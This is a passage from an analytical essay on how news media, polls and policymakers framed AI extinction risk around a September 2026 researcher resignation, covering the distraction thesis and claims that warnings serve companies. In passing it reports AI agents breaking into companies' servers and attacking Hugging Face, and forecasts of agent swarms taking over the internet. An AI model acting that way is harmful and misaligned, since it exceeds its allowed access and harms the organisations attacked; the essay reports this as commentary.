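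Goode also notices that journalists use Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, as shorthand for the danger of AI in sensational articles and to mock people who believe in that danger in sober ones. A researcher would therefore learn very little about how frightened the writers were by counting mentions of Skynet.

Even careful journalists can fall back on film plots when they explain AI risk. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a September 2026 explainer in the Hindustan Times, says that people who fear extinction aren't usually worried about the *Terminator* films coming true. It describes misalignment correctly, but a paragraph later its example is a "malevolent AI system" that spreads a secret bioweapon.

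### What newspapers have printed

Fear of losing control of AI was growing in the news well before ChatGPT. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz collected paragraphs about AI published in *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. They paid people online to rate how optimistic each paragraph was and to mark particular hopes and worries. Optimistic coverage outnumbered pessimistic coverage by about two or three to one. Towards the end of the period, worries about losing control took up a growing share of the coverage, but so did hopes for AI in healthcare.

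Coverage after ChatGPT's release was probably more pessimistic, at least in Britain. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins sorted 671 British newspaper headlines from the first five months of 2023 by theme and found that warnings of impending danger were prominent. Their study and Fast and Horvitz's cover different countries and use different methods, so comparing them can't establish how large the change was.

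Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release. They analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. From each article they kept only the text within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot" or "artificial intelligence", about 84 words on average. They also conducted 57 interviews with 44 people who work in AI. Thirty of the interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part both times.

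To find frames in that much text, the researchers used a program to turn each word into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. A second program looked for recurring patterns from which it could approximately rebuild all the lists. Each pattern is a topic, which the researchers named based on the words closest to it.

In newspapers, the words closest to the topic labelled "Dystopia" were "dystopian future", "science fiction", "sci-fi" and "dystopian". On Twitter, the words closest to "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Newspapers therefore used the vocabulary of fiction when they wrote about AI and dystopia, while on Twitter both the singularity and utopia had become associated with extinction. These associations don't show what people believe, because someone who posts that AI will never wipe out humanity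 strengthens the same pattern as someone who posts that it will.

The interviews were better at showing how people react to a frame. When participants discussed the ethics of AI, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks and seldom weighed one against the other. One of them, Sergio, said that when he hears "catastrophic" or other big words, "I switch off completely". A frightening frame may therefore lose part of its audience. However, Anthis and colleagues found their participants through LinkedIn events and don't present them as typical, even of AI workers. They also say they did not measure whether frames change the course of AI development.

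### Do frightening stories change minds?

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This link is hard to interpret because the films may have caused the opposition, but people who already distrust military robots may also choose to watch more of these films.

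AI experts show a similar pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 of them. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The least worried experts tended to know the fewest ideas from AI safety research, and only 21 percent of all those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. Learning these ideas may make experts worry, or experts who already worry may seek them out.

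To tell whether stories change readers' views or just attract readers who already hold them, researchers have to assign the reading at random. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this online with about 10,800 people and found that reading about extinction raised concern about catastrophic risks, although they mainly wanted to know whether it crowded out other worries. Fiction can also reduce unease. Martina Mara and Markus Appel gave some people a short science-fiction story before they met a humanlike robot, and those people found the robot less eerie than people who hadn't read the story.

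*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a much larger shift among the surveyed audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards, when 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change).

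An ordinary news story probably wouldn't produce a 20-point shift. The reported statistics imply that only about 80 or 90 people answered both times. They had chosen to attend a talk on AI and extinction, and already put the risk at even odds when they arrived. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting among people who seem convinced. The audience heard a case argued at length, with a two-sided conversation, which is very different from watching *The Terminator*.

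Together, these studies make it likely that reading or hearing about extinction raises concern about it, at least briefly. They are much weaker evidence that films do the same, or that the concern lasts.

### How the question changes the answer

Polls can measure how many people fear AI, but the number depends heavily on the question. Between 2023 and 2025, the polling company YouGov, the research group Rethink Priorities, the Pew Research Center and the Future of Life Institute asked American adults four different questions.

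| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023 | How concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46 percent very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | Which threat was most likely to cause human extinction | 4 percent chose AI, 42 percent nuclear war |
| Pew, June 2025 | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited | 50 percent more concerned, 10 percent more excited |
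| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64 percent said never, or only once it is proven safe and controllable |

The first two polls come from the same few months, and one result is more than ten times the other. Both can be correct, because a person can be somewhat concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everybody. Writers will quote YouGov to show that the public is terrified, or Rethink Priorities to show that it isn't.

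Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, so the 50 percent figure includes people who worry about their jobs, their privacy or their children's homework. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the policy it asked about in its poll, and few people would say a company should build something before anyone knows it is safe.

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, which makes changes in its results more informative. The share who said they were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, and it stayed at about that level through June 2025. The 2023 jump coincided with both the first open letters about extinction and the arrival of ChatGPT in schools and offices, and Pew's figures can't separate the two. If extinction stories were the main cause, one might have expected concern to keep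 rising as the stories multiplied, but it did not.

All four polls came before September 2026, when the subject received far more attention than in 2023.

### One resignation in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

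NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes the thread at length. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In this sentence, his most quoted, he was reporting what his colleagues believe, which he was in a good position to know whether or not they are right. He also wrote that senior staff sound calmer in the press than they do in private, and he thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

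Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent. He added that the risk from present models was low, and that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

Coxon made similar distinctions in interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", because the worst current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. According to Mint, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he expected the pressure to grow. But he also told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, a much more alarming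 claim than his original post made.

As the story spread, journalists merged the two men's claims. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, reporting that a researcher had put the chance of extinction before the next football World Cup at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade comes to about 4 percent by the summer of 2030. He may well think most of the risk falls in the early years, but he didn't say so in his post.

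O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, mistakenly attributed the estimate of about 10 percent to Coxon himself. NDTV reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had spent three years in the industry and only four months at Anthropic. Both mistakes are small, but they make the warning sound more precise or more authoritative than it was. Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist advising science communicators, points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that Coxon's "could" is conditional and tends to disappear when people repeat the warning as a date. He adds that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that nobody will survive.

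Headlines also framed the risk of extinction as different kinds of problem. O'Connell quotes one from the *Financial Times*, "Why the AI race has its creators fearing human extinction", which names the AI race as a cause and so hints at a remedy. *The New York Times* asked how humans were supposed to "process" the possibility that AI could end humanity, which presents the risk more as bad news for readers to come to terms with than as a decision somebody is making.

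Hubinger had given much the same warning in a talk in 2022, when he worked for a little-known non-profit, and hardly anyone noticed. reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek article based on reporting by *The Washington Post*, suggests two reasons why it later drew attention. By 2026 Hubinger was a team leader at a company preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and AI agents had recently broken into companies' servers. Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the newspaper that the same predictions had circulated for years but that the public was now more anxious.

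The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares Coxon's thread, which followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, to a cockroach in a flat. Someone who sees one assumes there are more, and the article treats the thread as another sign of a wider problem.

The story barely changed between 2022 and 2026, but the events and the standing of the people telling it changed a great deal. This is evidence against the idea that dystopian stories create fear of AI by themselves. The films may still have mattered, because they gave people a way to interpret a break-in by software agents, but a familiar plot was evidently not enough to get attention in 2022.

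### Who counts as an expert?

Within two days of Coxon's post, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from "9 AI experts", including current and former staff of the leading AI companies. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports a less quotable remark that Hinton made to the BBC, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

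In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where the claims of AI danger came from. He thinks they assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. In his view, the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and politicians and journalists have few ways to question what technologists tell them. He therefore wants critics to challenge the framing rather than the probabilities.

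Ball cites Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Her complaint covers people in the industry who promote AI as well as those who fear it, and Ball adds that the two groups are less distinct than they seem. A reporter who quotes an enthusiastic executive and a frightened engineer for balance has still quoted two people from the same industry, who probably agree that superintelligence is coming.

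The strength of this objection depends on the claim. Coxon is a better witness than any outside scholar to what people at Anthropic say to one another. Insiders also see evidence of how fast models are improving that companies keep from everyone else, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its report. But the claim that AI could kill everyone also depends on facts about pathogens, nuclear weapons and the resilience of governments, and people learn little about those from training language models. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* relays this point from Marcus, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies both disconcerting and plausible.

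Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the American government. He and his colleagues examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that the threat "cannot be ruled out", but that all three routes require human action and that anyone attempting them would have to overcome major obstacles. Vermeer calls the estimates of extinction risk "prophecies" because each rests on critical assumptions that nobody can test, according to the L.A. Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

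The choice of expert also determined which number the public heard. The Irish Times reports a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times as high and covers a much shorter period. Another group of nine forecasters had put the chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she takes the spread of the estimates as a sign that everybody is guessing. If she is right, leading with a number was a mistake, because no choice of experts would have produced a reliable one.

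Defenders of the insiders can point to their record of predictions. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told *The Washington Post* that he had not taken seriously a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would take over the work of software engineers. Lambert now leaves his own coding to AI. He credits people in AI safety with remarkable foresight about the technology, but he doesn't think being right about recent trends makes their more speculative predictions true.

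From 2009 to 2019, Émile Torres belonged to the movement behind many of these warnings. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres objects that journalists interview people such as Bostrom, Kokotajlo, Soares and Coxon without knowing the worldview they share or its part in starting the race for superintelligence. This kind of information is useful to readers even if they haven't decided who the real experts are, just as it would be useful to know the politics of an economist who predicts a crash.

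Ball's description of the coverage is only partly fair. The L.A. Times, The Irish Times, Harford and Talking Points Memo all questioned the forecasts in September or October, and a national magazine carried Bender's own criticism. But most of these pieces were commentary published after the first wave of coverage, when the 10 percent figure was already famous. Establishing how typical they were would require counting who was quoted, and how early, in a representative sample of the coverage.

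Anthis and colleagues mention another frame that critics can use quickly, that alarming claims about AI are a "marketing ploy". This charge is so familiar that Coxon answered it in his thread before anyone had raised it, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Whatever the companies' motives, the charge is hard to apply to him because he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested.

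### From headlines to official documents

State and federal lawmakers in the United States repeated Hubinger's concern within days. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported on a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. According to the L.A. Times, the prospectus included a warning that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity".

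On the same day, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

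"Superintelligence" was a specialist term when Bostrom used it as a book title in 2014. Its appearance in the title of a White House document shows that officials now expect the public to recognise it, but not that they share Bostrom's beliefs. Similarly, companies list dangers in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so "existential risks" can appear in the prospectus on a lawyer's advice even if nobody who approved the text worries about them.

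The accord adopted even less of the campaigners' remedy. They want a halt or a ban, but it calls for auditors and board committees, which governments usually require of banks. In Entman's terms, the White House adopted the campaigners' name for the problem but attached a remedy from ordinary corporate regulation that the companies' own heads were willing to sign up to.

It is also unclear where the word came from. It could have come from campaigners, from news coverage of Coxon, or from the companies, which had used it for years to describe what they hoped to build. The summer's break-ins gave the government a reason to act whatever word it used. Stronger evidence of influence would be an early draft without the word, an official's account of why it was added, or a requirement in the accord that makes sense only if someone involved took extinction seriously. An outside auditor doesn't meet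 that test, because one would be useful even if the worst AI could ever do was break into another company's servers.

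## Do warnings of extinction distract from harms already happening?

Critics have answered most prominent warnings about extinction with the distraction thesis, the complaint that such warnings draw attention and resources away from the damage AI systems already do. In June 2023, shortly after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors as comparing the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors also wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the arguments for regulation.

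The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, had made a similar complaint that March in reply to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Their reply, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), warns against being distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and names three harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread, and power concentrates in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They said the pause letter addressed none of these harms, which isn't quite right, since they also praised its proposal for watermarks to identify synthetic media.

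Natasha Lennard revived this argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), an essay for The Intercept published six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Altman, Musk and Amodei had just called for a slowdown. Lennard found their timing suspicious, because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She didn't think it worth guessing whether the executives were sincere, because sincere or not, talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing the known harms.

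The thesis combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- People who hear about extinction care less about present harms.
- News and politics give present harms less room.
- Money and law follow the attention.

None of them requires anybody to intend the distraction.

### What headlines do to readers

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how warnings of extinction could distract people from present harms. Problems such as misinformation and lost privacy look trivial next to human extinction, so people may stop worrying about them.

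The best test of this is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

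The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
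| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will seem to be confirmed by chance, so they applied a stricter standard. Only the first figure, a small rise in concern, clearly meets it. The fall of 0.42 narrowly misses it, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05.

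That near miss deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, because if the prospect of extinction makes other problems seem trivial, one would expect people to rate their impact lower. But the third study, which was larger, found a slight rise instead. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, so any distraction of this kind is probably small. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

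The survey experiment can't show the effect of months of coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. By 2024 they had also lived through a year of news about extinction, and even the control group had to rate statements about it, so the experiment compared people who had heard slightly more about the subject with people who had heard slightly less. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm a nine, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and invited some to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

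In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That wording describes the evidence better than the title does. No other team seems to have repeated the experiments, and the audience for such warnings has since become much larger. Coxon's post drew many times the 6.1 million views that Fortune (2026) reports for a similar post in May 2024 by Jan Leike, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI.

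### What the news covers

Warnings of extinction have not pushed present harms out of the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using a language model, they identified 47,731 negative effects of AI described in 16,312 articles. Societal risks appeared in 50.6 percent of the coverage and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent, fifth out of six categories.

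*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries, uses different categories, and reports similar results. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage, and misinformation accounted for about a fifth of coverage in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

These counts show that journalists write far more about present harms than about extinction, even in the period that includes the 2023 open letters. They don't show how much journalists would have written about present harms without those letters. Suppose a newspaper printed 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI before ChatGPT, 90 of them about present harms, and 300 a year afterwards, 210 of them about present harms. A defender of the warnings could point out that coverage of present harms more than doubled, and a critic could answer that its share fell from 90 to 70 percent. Neither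 figure shows what the newspaper would have covered if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The totals can also hide the neglect of a particular harm. Environmental risks appeared in only 1.86 percent of the coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the figure for existential risks. That partly supports Lennard's complaint about data centres. But societal and legal risks took up much more space than existential risks did, so they are at least as likely to have displaced coverage of environmental risks.

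The researchers could analyse only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, because most had disappeared or were behind paywalls. Both studies also predate September 2026, when the critics' case would be strongest.

### What governments and funders did

In Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that corporate research reports direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they consider toothless and aimed at theoretical threats. Another example is the summit at Bletchley Park that November, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse, sudden advances or loss of control. The fourth dealt with harm to society, such as threats to elections and fairness.

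In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally focuses on global dangers, as climate summits focus on warming and leave local air pollution to others. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. He and his colleagues point out that Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, still dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

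Later events don't show that warnings of extinction drew attention away from present harms either. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including both its measures against bias and its reporting rules for powerful models. That autumn, Newsom signed two AI laws two weeks apart. One requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the other requires companies that offer companion chatbots to plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

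The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of harm. It bans practices such as social scoring, sets duties for AI used in hiring and lending, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. Legislators added the duties on powerful models during negotiations and kept the rest, the opposite of what one would expect if the distraction thesis were true. But the text doesn't show how well or how soon regulators will enforce each part.

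*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines four kinds of rules for general-purpose AI, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. Only the EU has binding law for all four that applies across all sectors. If fear of extinction had dominated lawmakers' attention, one might expect more of these rules, since they are the most relevant to very capable models.

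The largest count of American policy comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). It uses an AI model's classifications of 684 federal documents on AI, enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026. Each document received a score for how thoroughly it covered 24 kinds of risk. System security, robustness and governance failures came up more often than most socioeconomic and environmental harms. The documents seldom mentioned environmental damage or the devaluation of human work.

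The categories in this count don't match the two sides of the dispute, so it supports the critics less than it first appears to. A law that makes AI systems harder to hack, for example, protects a hospital's patients today and might also help contain a superintelligence. The documents also seldom mentioned the risks of many AI agents interacting, which is what went wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Federal policy therefore neglected a danger that also worries people who warn of extinction. The count probably makes present harms look less regulated than they are, because it leaves out most general laws, such as those against employment discrimination, which apply whether or not an employer uses AI.

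There is even less evidence about money. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its annual funding by about two-thirds. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period. So funders did not abandon the field in the months when extinction first became a major news story. But a few grants can't show whether the field would have received more without that story, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the money going to each side since. No published study seems to have sorted the state laws of 2025 and 2026 by the kind of harm they address, either.

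### When one subject displaces another

Swoboda and colleagues present the thesis as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives who favour self-regulation, companies steering public discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

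Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the warnings. More money could pay for work on both extinction risk and harms already happening. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products.

Their main objection is to the second premise, because attention isn't always fixed. Each minute spent on extinction takes a minute from present harms only if the total time for AI stays the same. An editor who allows ten AI stories a week has to drop one to run a story about extinction. If the editor drops a football report instead, present harms get as much coverage as before. They may even get more attention, if readers who came for a story about extinction also read about biased hiring software.

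Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the thesis is largely unsupported. But they mostly show that attention to present harms did not fall, which supports only a weaker conclusion. All kinds of public interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, so present harms could have received more attention than before even if warnings of extinction drew some away. They concede that some distraction is possible, and that the two kinds of risk can call for different measures. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little about a system that pursues unintended goals.

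### A distraction can be worth having

Even if warnings of extinction do distract from harms already happening, that doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small. If a hurricane warning distracts a town council from discussing potholes, whether the council was wrong to stop discussing them depends on how likely and how severe the hurricane is.

Price bases his reply to *Nature* on the rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 for each Space Shuttle launch, while its engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very rough upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everybody. Even the superforecasters' estimate for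 AI, 0.38 percent by 2100, is about 38,000 times that limit.

He thinks it was reckless of *Nature*'s editors to dismiss the danger without nearly the expertise needed to rule it out. He anticipates the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is weaker if, as Véliz suspects, the experts are guessing. The rule also only identifies risks too serious to ignore, and doesn't help a regulator divide time between a possible catastrophe and a benefits system that is wrongly cutting off payments now.

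The critics have a better case when they argue that extinction warnings crowd other harms off institutions' agendas. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues, argues that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't answer this. A voter can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, and a minister can push only a few bills through in a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

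Limited time does not determine which subjects will be neglected, however. Richards and his colleagues were mostly worried about problems outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Politicians can also avoid being distracted by warnings of extinction. The United Kingdom's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The House still accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

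How much the two subjects compete also depends on the remedy. In a *Time* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan recommend measures, such as audits, that would help with both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news would probably handle a pandemic badly. Reducing present harms like this one could therefore also reduce future risks.

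But a moratorium on training larger models wouldn't help someone whom an existing system has wrongly refused a loan. An appeals process might help that person but wouldn't stop a superintelligence, so measures like these compete for hearings and staff. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) therefore object to the emphasis on AGI, though they don't dismiss long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, they urge governments to concentrate on who is accountable for AI systems.

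Researchers could test this version of the thesis with newspaper and legislative records from September 2026. If Lennard is right, newspapers and legislatures gave data centres and classroom AI less attention after Coxon's post than would be expected from the summer's trend. No one seems to have made this comparison yet.

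## Whose interests does the story of an imminent threat serve?

Unlike the distraction thesis, a related critique from political economy depends on who gives the warnings. Many of the people who warn about superintelligence run companies that are trying to build it, and the critique's proponents ask what these people gain when the public believes them.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, gave one of the fullest versions in December 2025. He lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, and he calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power." With additions from other critics, the argument has four steps:

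1. Calling a product dangerous is a way of saying that it is powerful.
2. Power attracts investors and customers.
3. Danger makes the companies indispensable, because governments need advice from people who understand the product.
4. Governments then write rules for extreme risks, which may burden smaller rivals and leave the companies' way of making money alone.

### How a warning could pay

Most products don't become more attractive when their makers call them dangerous, but AI may, because the ability that makes a system frightening, carrying out a long plan without help, is also one that customers will pay for. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle a few work emails. By contrast, nobody would buy a car because its maker warned that it might decide to run over crowds of people,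 a warning that Jack Clark of Anthropic imagines Ford giving about its faster cars in a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

Investors and customers, however, want different things. An investor buys a share in what AI may become, so a frightening forecast can raise the price. O'Sullivan thinks this is why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, since nobody expects ordinary profits from a company that is building humanity's last invention. But a bank that wants to automate its letters needs software that follows instructions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A company would therefore gain most by warning that AI in general is dangerous but that its own AI is safer.

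O'Sullivan also argues that forecasts of AGI in five to twenty years suit the companies, because the date is near enough to justify huge investment and far enough away to put off accountability. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That forecast can be checked by the autumn of 2027.

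The third step, in which danger makes the companies indispensable, is easy to find in their own documents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warns of catastrophe and suggests that Anthropic is best placed to deal with it. The Indian Express' opinion article *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) finds the same message in the 2023 pause letter, which it reads as telling governments to believe that AI is immensely powerful, listen to the experts and stay out of the way. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx, writing in September 2026, doubts that the industry is the most trustworthy source on where AI is heading.

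The fourth step is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, warn that licences, computing thresholds and expensive compliance procedures could favour the leading laboratories over small developers and open-source projects. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, but half the income of a start-up that earns $20 million. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that the effect depends on the details of the rules. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks, for example, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties would not apply to the start-up.

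The critics also disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan says they want as little regulation as possible, while Luccioni and LaCroix say strict rules may suit them. Each could be right about some company at some time, but a critic who holds both views at once can explain any position a company takes and so can't predict which one it will take.

### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

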